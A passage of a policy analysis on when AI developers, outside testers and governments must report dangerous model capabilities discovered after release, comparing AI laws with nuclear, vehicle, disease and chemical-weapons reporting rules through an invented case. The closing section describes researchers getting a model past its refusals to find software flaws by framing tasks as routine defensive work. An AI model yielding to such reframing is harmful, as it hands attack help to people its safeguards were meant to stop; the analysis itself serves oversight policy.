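| EU notice, smaller model, if the provider's knowledge counts | Laboratory tells the developer | 10 September | 24 September |
| EU notice, smaller model, if only the provider's evaluation counts | Developer reproduces the result | 24 September | 8 October |
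| EU serious-incident report | None | None | No duty |
| EU Code, regular update | Release with the first Model Report | 1 March | 1 September |
| EU Code, update after new evidence | Laboratory tells the developer | 10 September | A reasonable time, plus five business days after confirmation |
| California incident report | None | None | No duty |
| New York incident report | None | None | No duty, if its definition follows California's |
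| Illinois incident report | None | None | Probably no duty |

The developer published its finding on 8 October, but that wouldn't by itself satisfy these rules, because each one requires the developer to inform a particular authority. The developer's formal determination on 1 October doesn't start any of the clocks in the table, although confirming the updated Model Report that day would start the five-day period for sending it.

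### Guidance and enforcement so far

Official guidance has focused on incidents. The European Commission (2025) issued draft guidance on reporting serious incidents with high-risk AI systems, but it doesn't cover the separate duty for the most advanced models. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes a template the Commission has since published for reporting serious incidents with those models. The template doesn't establish when a provider must notify the Commission of a dangerous ability discovered after release.

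There has been little time for enforcement to settle the question. The Commission's help desk gave 2 August 2026 as the start date for enforcing the AI Act, and the New York and Illinois laws aren't yet in force. California's *SB 53* exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, so outsiders can't request them under that law. The state lists 1 January 2027 as the due date for the first annual report to the legislature on incidents reviewed by the state's emergency office. That report might show how developers have interpreted "discovering", if there were any incidents to report.

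### What if the developer ignored an earlier warning?

Suppose that on 5 August an independent researcher emailed the developer a 54% result obtained with the July scaffold, with the logs attached, and that an employee read the email but did nothing. The developer's knowledge date, the day it learned or should have learned that the model had reached the threshold, would then arguably be 5 August rather than 10 September.

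The next table shows how much a developer could gain under each law by ignoring the warning. For the state laws, it assumes that a legislature has made such findings reportable but otherwise kept the present wording.

| Wording | Due date without the August warning | Due date with the August warning |
|---|---|---|
| California, "discovering", if a credible message is enough | 25 September | 20 August |
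| California, "discovering", if the developer must confirm the result | 9 October | 9 October |
| New York, "determining" | 4 October | 4 October |
| New York, reasonable belief | 13 September | 8 August |
| Illinois, "learning" | 13 September | 8 August, if the message is enough |
| EU notice for a smaller model, if the provider's knowledge counts | 24 September | 19 August |

If the clock starts only when the developer determines that an incident occurred, the developer can postpone the deadline by ignoring the August message. New York came close to adopting only that trigger. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces a memo in which the governor described the planned deadline as 72 hours from the determination. The final law also starts the clock when the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief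 that an incident occurred. A developer therefore can't wait for certainty, though it can still dispute whether the facts were strong enough. An email with logs and a named scaffold would probably meet the standard, but an anonymous post with no evidence probably wouldn't.

California's "discovering" could mean either receiving a claim or confirming it. In ordinary speech, people discover something when they find out that it is true, which an unchecked claim may not be. But fifteen days is long enough to do some checking, which suggests that the period may include the investigation. In the invented case, the developer took fourteen days to reproduce the laboratory's result. If the clock started with the laboratory's message, the developer would have one day left to report under California's law. New York's 72 hours would run out eleven days before the developer finished checking, so the developer's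 first report there would have to say that the result was unconfirmed.

The August warning also matters under the EU Code. The developer would have been aware of grounds for an update from 5 August, and doing nothing for the five weeks before the laboratory wrote would be hard to defend as reasonable. The warning would also make it harder to justify skipping the 1 September update by claiming that nothing had changed. Under the literal reading of Article 52, the warning would not affect the deadline for a smaller model, which passed in January regardless of what the developer knew.

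The case is harder to decide if nobody opened the email. The developer wouldn't have learned the facts, so New York's reasonable-belief clock might not have started. The Code requires companies to monitor their models after release, and its suggested methods include reporting channels, rewards for people who find faults, and watching public forums and software repositories. A developer that left its reporting inbox unread might breach that duty. But the Code's deadline for an update runs from when the company "becomes aware" of the grounds. Neither that wording nor New York's expressly covers constructive knowledge, meaning facts the law treats a party as knowing because a careful party would have found them out.

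## How do older reporting rules treat a hazard found late?

Nuclear, vehicle, health and arms-control authorities have long dealt with hazards that existed before anybody noticed them. Their rules require a company or government to report a hazard even if it has not yet hurt anyone, whereas the American AI laws mostly require a report only after harm. The older rules also offer several ways to date a late discovery, one of which helps in the case of the warning email that nobody opened.

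### Nuclear components and the limit on evaluation

A valve for a nuclear plant can leave the factory with a fault that nobody sees for years. The American rules for this are in NRC's *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance* (1977), usually known as Part 21, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They distinguish a deviation from a defect. A deviation is a departure from the technical requirements in the purchase contract. It becomes a defect if an evaluation shows that it could create a substantial safety hazard. The company then has to go through four steps:

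1. Discovery happens when the company completes the document that first identifies a deviation with a possible link to a substantial safety hazard.
2. The company evaluates the deviation as soon as practicable, and within 60 days of discovery at most. If it can't finish, it must send the regulator an interim report within the same 60 days, describing the deviation and giving a date for the end of the evaluation.
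3. If the company finds a defect, it must tell a director or responsible officer within five working days of finishing the evaluation.
4. The director must notify the regulator within two days of hearing this, and send a written report within 30 days.

The 60-day cap matters because a company has most reason to go slowly during the evaluation, since a finding of "defect" may mean replacing parts in dozens of plants. If the only deadline ran from the end of the evaluation, a company could avoid it by never finishing. With the cap, a company that is still unsure on day 60 has to report that it is unsure. It can still wrongly conclude that there is no defect, but it must keep the evaluation for at least five years, and inspectors can read it. The cap remains in the current text, eCFR's *Notification of failure to comply or existence of a defect*, and the regulator repeats it in Part 53, a separate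 set of reactor rules in the eCFR.

The definition of discovery is weak because it depends on someone completing a document, so a company can delay the start of the 60 days by putting off the document. Part 21 partly closes this gap by also requiring a director who obtains information "reasonably indicating" a defect to notify the regulator. That requirement makes no mention of documents.

In the invented case, suppose the developer wrote up the laboratory's message on the day it arrived, 10 September. It then had until 9 November to finish its evaluation or send an interim report, and it finished the evaluation on 1 October. If a director heard the result that day, the first notice was due by 3 October. If the company used all five working days to tell the director, the notice was due by 10 October. A strict regulator might count the laboratory's repeated 58% as information reasonably indicating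 a defect. In that case, if a director had read the message on 10 September, the notice would have been due by 12 September.

### Car defects and the General Motors ignition switch

American car manufacturers have a shorter deadline, but they have more control over when it starts. Under *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports*, the rules of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a manufacturer must report a defect within five working days after it "has been determined to be safety related". Either the manufacturer or the agency can make that determination, and the rules set no limit on how long the manufacturer may take to make it. The truck maker International Harvester asked for fifteen days instead of five, according to a letter the agency sent it (Carter, 1971, *FMVSR Interpretation*). The extra ten days would have made little difference, because a manufacturer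 can take years to make the determination that starts the deadline.

General Motors (GM) took about a decade to recall cars with a defective ignition switch. In the early 2000s it began fitting the Chevrolet Cobalt and other small cars with a switch that turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a jolt could move the key out of the "run" position, which stopped the engine, cut the power steering and kept the airbags from inflating. GM's engineers knew by 2005 that the switch could slip, but the company treated this as a customer convenience issue. Anton Valukas, a lawyer whom GM hired to investigate, reported in 2014 that the engineers hadn't understood the effect on the airbags. A Wisconsin state trooper had identified that effect in 2007 while investigating a fatal crash, and his report was in GM's files.

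A GM committee decided on a recall on 31 January 2014. GM reported the defect five working days later, on 7 February, which met the five-day deadline if the clock started with the committee's decision, but the agency treated the report as late. In May 2014 GM admitted that it had broken the reporting rule and agreed to pay $35 million, then the maximum civil penalty. In 2015 it paid another $900 million to settle a criminal case in which prosecutors accused it of concealing the defect from the agency, starting in the spring of 2012. GM's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

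### What a company should have known

The agency could treat GM's report as late because American courts apply constructive knowledge to car defects. In 1983, in a case about brakes that locked on an earlier GM model, a federal court held that a manufacturer's duty to notify begins when it determines, or should have determined, that its cars have a safety defect. Otherwise a manufacturer could escape the duty by declining to reach a conclusion. GM eventually won that case because the government couldn't prove the defect, but the principle still applies.

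For an AI developer, constructive knowledge could cover only the evidence it already holds, or also the evidence it would have found by looking. Even the narrower version covers the independent researcher's email of 5 August, whether or not anyone opened it, just as it didn't help GM that its engineers had overlooked the trooper's report. This developer later took fourteen days to reproduce a result, so a careful developer would have confirmed the email's claim by 19 August. Under the car rule, its report would have been due on 26 August, more than a week before the laboratory ran its test.

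The broader version would apply even if nobody had written to the developer. If allowed a month to try the July scaffold, the developer would have had to report by 27 August. This version gives developers a reason to keep testing, but a regulator who already knew which scaffold worked would have to decide which of many new ones a careful developer would have tried. The GM case better supports the narrower version, because the evidence against GM was in its own files.

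Regulators can also rely less on the company's judgement by collecting the raw evidence themselves. Under the vehicle agency's 2002 early-warning rule, published by GovInfo, larger manufacturers must report deaths in the United States that they learn of through a claim against them or a notice alleging that a possible defect was the cause. An AI regulator could require developers to pass on every outside claim that comes with logs and a named method, whether or not they believe it. The regulator would still need people to read the reports. In 2007 a panel at the vehicle agency considered the airbag failures in GM's cars and declined to open an investigation.

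A company that has made an honest mistake needs some reason to correct it. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) protects people from criminal, but not civil, penalties for misleading the vehicle agency if they didn't know the violation would lead to a fatal or serious accident and they correct the missing or faulty report within 30 days. Part 21 is lenient in a different way, in that directors of suppliers without a nuclear licence face a penalty only if they "knowingly and consciously" fail to notify. Licence holders can face one without proof that they acted knowingly and consciously.

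### Disease outbreaks

The International Health Regulations bind nearly every country. Under Article 6, a state must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of assessing an event on its territory that may be a public health emergency of international concern. The state must notify if officials answer yes to at least two of four questions: is the event's effect on health serious, is the event unusual or unexpected, could it spread across borders, and could it lead to restrictions on travel or trade? A few diseases, such as smallpox, always require notification.

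Starting the clock with an assessment encourages the kind of delay seen at GM. The Regulations limit this by requiring states to be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours. Under Article 9, other states must also, as far as practicable, tell the WHO within 24 hours of receiving evidence of a risk abroad that has shown up in travellers, goods or disease-carrying animals. The WHO can also use unofficial reports, which it asks the state concerned to verify. That state has 24 hours to send a first reply. A government therefore can't keep an outbreak from the WHO simply by not assessing it.

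Before 2005 the Regulations covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. SARS, which appeared in southern China in November 2002, wasn't on the list, and China didn't report the outbreak to the WHO until February 2003. The 2005 revision replaced the list with the four questions, which can cover new diseases. An AI law that lists particular incidents has the same weakness as the old list. The laboratory's result caused none of the listed harms, but it would probably have met the health test because it was unexpected and anyone in any country could download the scaffold.

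### Old chemical weapons

States that joined the Chemical Weapons Convention had 30 days to declare the chemical weapons they possessed. But farmers and builders in Belgium and France still dig up gas shells from the First World War, which their governments couldn't have declared before they were found. The Convention's Verification Annex therefore gives a state 180 days from discovery to report old chemical weapons found after it joins. "Old" means made before 1925, or made between 1925 and 1946 and now too decayed to use. A state that meets this deadline hasn't broken the Convention, even though the shells were already in its soil when it made its first declaration.

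Inspectors then check whether the weapons fit the definition. Without that check, a government could hide a usable stockpile and, if someone exposed it, claim to have just found it. An AI rule that protected late discovery would need a similar check. In the invented case, a regulator would read the developer's test logs from February onwards. If the logs included a run with the larger token budget and a score of 52%, the developer would have discovered the ability long before September, and the protection wouldn't apply.

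### The four rules applied to the invented case

The table assumes that the developer has the duty and that it recorded the laboratory's message on 10 September. As before, the year is 2027.

| Rule | What starts the reporting period | Limit on evaluation | Time to report | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear components | A director hears that the evaluation found a defect | 60 days from discovery | 2 days | 10 October |
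| Car defects | Determination on 1 October | None | 5 working days | 8 October |
| Car defects, with the August email | The date by which the developer should have determined it, 19 August | Whatever a careful company would need | 5 working days | 26 August |
| Disease outbreaks | End of the assessment | 48 hours for urgent reports | 24 hours | 13 September |
| Old chemical weapons | Discovery on 10 September | None | 180 days | 8 March 2028 |

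The deadlines, counted from the same message, differ by almost six months, mainly because the hazards spread at different speeds. A shell that has been underground for a century will probably do no more harm in the next few months if people stay away from it, while an infection may double within days. A dangerous ability in a public model is more like the infection, since every day gives more people a chance to try the scaffold.

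Even so, 48 hours would be too short for most AI evaluations. The developer needed fourteen days to reproduce one cyber result, and a biological study with human participants takes much longer. An interim report, as in Part 21, would let the regulator set a short cap without requiring a conclusion by then. With a fourteen-day cap, the developer would have had to send either a finding or an interim report by 24 September. Part 21's actual cap of 60 days would have made no difference, since the developer finished well within it.

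A company might object that a short cap would produce many reports of results that turn out to be wrong. Part 21 limits this by starting the 60 days only for deviations that may be linked to a substantial safety hazard. An AI rule could start the clock only for claims that include logs, the method and a score above the threshold. A company under pressure might also rush doubtful evaluations to a negative finding, so the duty to keep negative evaluations matters as much as the cap.

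The protection for honest late discovery should cover only the period before the developer knew. On the evidence it had, the developer didn't break a reporting duty by saying nothing between March and September. The protection would end on 10 September, or on 5 August if the email counts. If it lasted longer, a developer could use the difficulty of finding the ability to excuse reporting it slowly.

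### A defect is there to be measured

These comparisons are seriously limited because an elicited ability, unlike a product defect, depends on both the product and a method that someone may invent years later. GM's switch was too loose when it left the factory, and anyone with the right instrument could have measured that on the same day. The July scaffold didn't exist when the developer released the model.

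Cryptography has a closer parallel. Engineers had used MD5, a formula for producing short fingerprints of files, for more than ten years when, in 2004, researchers published a practical way to make two different files with the same fingerprint. The formula hadn't changed, and it would be unreasonable to blame someone who chose it in 1992 for failing to report an attack that nobody had thought of.

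For AI models, a rule based on what the developer should have known at release should also account for which methods existed then. If the threshold concerned attackers who could spend $500 a task, a developer that didn't buy more tokens in February resembles a car maker that didn't measure a switch, and constructive knowledge applies much as it does to cars. It can't be dated to February for what the scaffold revealed, because the scaffold didn't exist yet.

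Negative results also stay valid longer for products than for AI models. If an engineer correctly finds that a valve meets its specification, a new tool won't make that finding wrong. But the developer's 31% result became a poor guide to the model's danger on 20 July, when the scaffold came out. Under a rule modelled on Part 21, a developer that had closed an evaluation with "no defect" would need to reopen it when a much better method appeared.

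The easiest part of these rules to apply to AI models is a notification clock that starts when the developer receives credible evidence of the hazard. A regulator can then enforce the deadline without first settling whether the hazard was present from the start or arose from a new method.

### When the developer and the finder are in different countries

Suppose the developer is in country A and the laboratory in country B. In the original story, the laboratory told only the developer, so neither government would have known before publication on 8 October. If the laboratory had told its own government on 3 September, B's government would have known about the model's dangerous ability a week before the developer did.

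The health rules give the main duty to the state where the event takes place, but a released model isn't in one place. Its developer is in country A, the demonstration happened in country B, and the servers may be in a third country. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a more useful rule for weapons that one state abandoned on another's territory. China has to declare the Japanese shells from the Second World War that it finds, and Japan has to provide the money, experts and equipment to destroy them. Under a similar rule for models, B would report what its laboratory found, and A would make sure that the developer investigated and restricted access.

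Each government's ability to check the other's claims depends mostly on who has the weights. If the weights are open, A and B can run the same scaffold on the same weights. If customers can reach the model only through the developer's servers, B can repeat its test only for as long as the developer allows it. If the developer blocks the scaffold or changes the model, B can no longer show that its first result was genuine. B also can't see the February tests, so it can't tell whether A's developer made an honest mistake. A can make the developer run the model, but it needs B's scaffold to reproduce the score.

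Sending the scaffold may mean giving a rival government a working method of attack. B could prove when it had the result without sending the scaffold by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of its logs on 3 September. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the logs' contents, but if B later releases them, anyone can check that they match. This would show that B had the logs on that date, though not that the result was correct.

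Both governments would have reasons to delay. A may want to protect its company's sales, or to avoid admitting that it accepted a weak test. B's intelligence service may want to use the method before A blocks it. Either government may first want to check whether its own country's models have the same ability. A might also suspect B of exaggerating the result to damage a competitor. These motives weaken once the method is public, as the July scaffold was, because criminals in both countries can use it and neither government gains much by keeping quiet.

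Prompt reporting can also harm the state that does it. South Africa told the WHO about the Omicron variant of the coronavirus on 24 November 2021, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. South African officials complained that the world was punishing them for good science. A government that expects other countries to ban its leading model after being notified has a similar reason to delay concluding its assessment.

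### The US–China incident channel

After several years of difficult talks, the United States and China have begun to build a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the two governments discussed an emergency line in 2023. When their delegations met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Beijing naturally sees American proposals to limit a capability as a trap. Interest revived in May 2026, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview alarmed both governments.

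Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials on 20 September, and the discussion did not cover chip export controls, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) describes the talks as part of the two countries' regular trade consultations. The White House announced an agreement five days after the proposal. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The American statement promises "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese statement uses "AI incidents" instead. The governments also set up a separate dialogue on risks and benefits, which was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S.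 and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

The announcement left out most of what a notification rule needs. The Greek technology site InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that it gave no starting date and didn't specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share. On 10 November, Bessent described a direct channel for the two sides to alert each other to serious incidents and said he expected them to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that he thought either side should be able to promptly warn the other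 about serious incidents involving its own models. Public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. The next day Trump announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported no details of what these would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. Bessent also described an understanding that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement after the talks included it. The Taiwanese news site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話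 登場* gave 27 November as the date of the next round of the AI dialogue, which was meant to work out the details of the cooperation.

The laboratory's result probably wouldn't go through this channel as its supporters have described it. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country might trigger an alert. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A high score on isolated practice systems involves neither unauthorised access nor serious harm. If each government warns only about its own country's models, the channel also has no obvious place for a warning from B about A's model.

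Triolo adds that both governments would first need to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Because current American laws generally don't require a developer to report a dangerous ability that has harmed nobody, the US government might have nothing to pass on. Even with such a requirement, Triolo thinks how long the channel lasted would depend on how well the two sides protected sensitive information, and a working scaffold for cyberattacks would be among the most sensitive things they could exchange.

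## Who has to notify, the developer or the finder?

Someone has to tell the government about a model's dangerous ability before the government can warn anyone else. In the invented case, the outside laboratory got its 58% result on 3 September and told the developer on 10 September. Only the laboratory could have reported the ability during that week, although restricting the model would have required the developer to act.

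### The case for each party

The developer can lower usage limits, block the scaffold or withdraw the model, and it can search its logs to see who else has used the method since July. It also has the February test records, which show whether the ability is new or somebody has merely found a safeguard bypass. An authority that heard only from the laboratory would have to ask the developer for all of this anyway. There are also few developers of advanced models, so a regulator can identify each of them and fine one that fails to notify.

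The developer has the most to lose from reporting. A report may lead to limits on a product that earns it money, and it amounts to admitting that the testing before release was weak. The finder usually has less at stake and always knows first. If the rule binds only the developer, no one has to report the ability until the finder chooses to tell the developer about it.

A duty on finders has its own problems. The laboratory knows that the model scored 58%, but it can't tell that this exceeds the developer's threshold of 50% unless the developer has published that threshold. Finders are also numerous and mostly unknown to the regulator. Criminals would ignore the duty, so it would bind mainly students, security firms and researchers, many of whom would have reported their findings anyway.

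A duty to report could also discourage testing, because people who don't test have nothing to report. Suppose a test is worth $10,000 to a laboratory after its costs, and reporting a dangerous result would take $50,000 in legal advice and staff time. If the laboratory expects a 10% chance of such a result, the expected cost of reporting is $5,000, so the test is still worth running. At a 30% chance, the expected cost is $15,000, and the laboratory does better by not testing. The duty therefore most deters testing of the models that are most likely to be dangerous. A short reporting form and protection from lawsuits would reduce this effect, and a large enough reward would reverse it.

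Finders can have reasons to exaggerate. A security firm may want publicity, and a rival developer may want to damage a competitor. Since the developer is tempted to play the result down, an authority will usually learn more by hearing from both.

### A shared duty

In one compromise, the finder could tell the developer, who would then check the claim and tell the authority. The finder would send one message and wouldn't have to work out which country's law applies. The authority would get a result that someone with full access to the model has checked.

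This fails if the developer is slow or hostile. A slow developer leaves the message in a queue. A hostile one can close the finder's account or threaten to sue over its terms of service, which often forbid attempts to get around safeguards. Meanwhile the finder has done its part and may assume that the authority knows.

People who look for software flaws have dealt with slow companies for decades. Google's Project Zero, which searches for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw and then publishes the details, so the maker has a reason to hurry. Publishing the method for eliciting a model's dangerous ability is riskier, because it would help attackers and the developer may have no quick fix. A finder who gets no answer from the developer could instead report to the authority in confidence.

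The table compares four possible rules in the invented case. It assumes that the finder has seven days from its result and the developer has fifteen days from the finder's message, and that both take the full time.

| Rule | Authority hears, if the developer cooperates | Authority hears, if the developer ignores the message | First report contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finder tells the authority | 10 September | 10 September | The laboratory's logs |
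| Finder tells the developer, which tells the authority | 25 September | Never | The developer's own result |
| The same, but the finder goes to the authority if the developer misses its deadline | 25 September | 26 September | The developer's own result, or the laboratory's logs |
| Finder tells the developer and copies in the authority | 10 September | 10 September | The laboratory's logs |

Letting the finder go to the authority after the developer misses its deadline keeps a dishonest developer from staying silent indefinitely, without changing anything for an honest one. For this to work, the developer has to send the finder proof that it has reported. If the finder instead copies the authority on its first report to the developer, the authority learns of the finding fifteen days sooner but has to decide what to do with an unchecked claim.

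### What EU law asks of people who build on a model

EU law places the duty to notify on the provider, and a laboratory that only tests the model isn't a provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain who counts as one. The Commission treats everything the provider does to a model from the start of its main training run as part of one lifecycle, and expects the provider to keep assessing its risks throughout, including after release.

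Someone who modifies a model can also become a provider, but only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to the law firm Slaughter and May in *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The European Commission uses training compute as the indicator of such a change. According to its *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers only if they use more than one-third of the original model's training compute.

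A modifier who can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a fixed value instead, which is one-third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, anyone who modifies such a model and exceeds the threshold takes on all the duties for models with systemic risk, including notifying the Commission.

Small-scale fine-tuning falls far below this line. Suppose the invented model has 300 billion parameters and its training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which puts the line at 10²⁵. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so fine-tuning on 500 worked attacks of 5,000 tokens each would take about 6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (2.5 × 10⁶) = 4.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, about one two-millionth of the line. Toolformer's fine-tuning, at roughly 0.1% of the original training compute, would also have fallen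 short by a factor of more than 300. A scaffold involves no training, so it counts as zero by this measure, however many tokens it uses.

The indicator therefore misses the changes that matter most here. A scaffold that takes a model from 31% to 58% arguably changes its capabilities significantly. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, so somebody could argue that a modification that takes little compute should count. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, and it deliberately set the threshold high so that most companies could build on existing models without taking on these duties. In practice, the builder of a dangerous scaffold doesn't have to notify the Commission.

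The Commission also reads the original developer's duty narrowly. Until it adopts further criteria, it accepts only two triggers for a notice under Article 52: training compute above 10²⁵ operations, and a large enough modification of a model with high-impact capabilities. On that reading, the developer of a smaller model doesn't have to notify the Commission of an ability found late, so the possible September and October deadlines worked out above for such a model don't apply. A court might still give more weight to the Act's broader wording.

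A late discovery clearly creates a duty in one case. If the European Commission has accepted a provider's argument that its model isn't among the most advanced, the provider must notify it again when the facts behind that decision change substantially, or when it becomes known that the information was substantially incomplete or incorrect. An outside laboratory's result could be enough to show either. The provider must notify the Commission no matter who made the discovery, and the guidelines don't specify how many days the provider has.

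### How outsiders can raise the alarm

Other finders have a voluntary route in the EU. The AI Act sets up a scientific panel of independent experts, who can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if they suspect a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The Commission can then designate the model as having systemic risk, and the provider's extra duties start when the provider learns of that decision. The laboratory could take its 58% result to the panel, but it doesn't have to, and the panel doesn't have to send an alert.

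The American state laws don't require finders to report either. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report incidents involving their own models, so even a large AI company has no duty to report what it finds in a rival's model. A finder doesn't become a frontier developer by fine-tuning somebody else's model with little computing power, because the definition depends on how much the company itself uses for training.

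California lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, but a test score doesn't count as one. Its whistleblower rules protect only certain employees of the developer, not the staff of an outside laboratory. The laws in New York and Illinois closely resemble California's and probably don't cover finders either.

### Proposals that would cover finders

O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) proposed a central US coordinator in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*. Finders would send it evidence of dangerous abilities, through mandatory or voluntary channels, and it would pass the important reports to defenders who could analyse them and respond. In the invented case, the coordinator could have warned the owners of exposed computer systems while the developer was still trying to reproduce the result. It could also notice that several models had gained the same ability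 from the same scaffold. But its files would contain working attack methods that other governments and criminals would want to steal.

President Trump has since ordered a clearinghouse with a narrower purpose. His executive order of 2 June 2026 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies. Companies take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for software flaws, checks those found and helps distribute repairs. If the laboratory had used the model to find a real flaw in a bank's software, the clearinghouse would have been the place to report it. The order doesn't direct the clearinghouse to collect reports that a model has become better at finding such flaws.

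*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) focuses on making outside testing easier. It recommends standard reports for flaws in AI systems, disclosure programmes with a broad scope, and legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules. It also recommends a shared way to send each report to every affected company, because many jailbreaks and other flaws work on several companies' models. A standard report with the model version, scaffold, token budget and logs might have saved the invented developer some of the fourteen days it took to reproduce the result. Because none of this forces a finder to report, it avoids the chilling effect described above but does little about finders who prefer to keep quiet.

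Goemans and colleagues look at companies that build products on other companies' models. Most such products, such as language-learning apps, add little to what the model can do, and they see no need for special duties in those cases. But a company whose coding assistant or general-purpose agent is far more capable than the model inside it is best placed to take at least some responsibility for the risk. It could test its own product and add safeguards, as model developers already do. Product liability and consumer protection laws often require some of this already. The model's developer can help by publishing what its own tests were for and where they fell short.

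This proposal is about managing risk and doesn't include a duty to notify. One would be easy to add, because a builder that tests its own product will often be the first to see the ability. But, as Goemans and colleagues admit, it is hard to pick out the few relevant builders from a very large number. A rule might cover only companies that sell a system and know that it raises a model's score on a published test by, say, 20 points. That would cover a firm selling an automated hacking agent without burdening the university laboratory in the invented case, but it would also miss whoever gave away the July scaffold.

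### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a finder's report led the American government to force a released model offline. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found that when Fable 5 refused a task, they could get it to identify software flaws by describing the task as routine defensive work. The government, Amazon and Anthropic disagree about how serious this was and about some of what happened next.

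Most of Amazon's side comes from unnamed sources. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. They sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent the same day and added that other companies' most advanced models worried him too. In public, Amazon said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. It did not confirm that it had spoken to officials, according to Arab News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*.

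Two gaps in this account affect the question of who had to notify. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), it was unclear whether Amazon tested the model on its own initiative or because the White House asked. If the White House asked, Amazon was acting more like a government tester than an independent finder. According to Kahn's *‘Fix this code’* (2026), it was also unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic. If that was only hours before the call, Anthropic had no real chance to report the problem itself.

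The government says Anthropic didn't take the warning seriously. At least five other companies also called officials, who then spent hours early on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials say the jailbreak opened up the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. A reported worry that a China-linked group might exploit it comes from anonymous sources, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

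Anthropic disputes this. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, without describing the threat. The formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. and barred all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that officials gave the company only verbal evidence. It also says that the company saw a demonstration that found a few minor, already known flaws, and confirmed that other public models could find them too.

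Anthropic also asked Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, to review Amazon's report. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argues that the researchers hadn't bypassed the safeguards. She says they had asked for the kind of help that defenders need every day, and that blocking it would make the model worse at defence. Moussouris has long experience and co-wrote the international standards for disclosing software flaws, but Anthropic chose her, and she believed that no other outside expert had read the report. About 100 security professionals signed a letter asking the government to lift the controls, but by her account they hadn't read the report, so their support is better evidence about the policy than about Amazon's findings.

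The best evidence on severity is Anthropic's comparison with weaker models, published on 30 June. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which Anthropic's first statement did not mention. Every other model Anthropic tried, including its much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Several less capable models also found all the flaws in Amazon's report. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a large financial stake in the result. Still, anyone with the report could repeat them, and the officials who described a much more serious breach offered no technical evidence for it.

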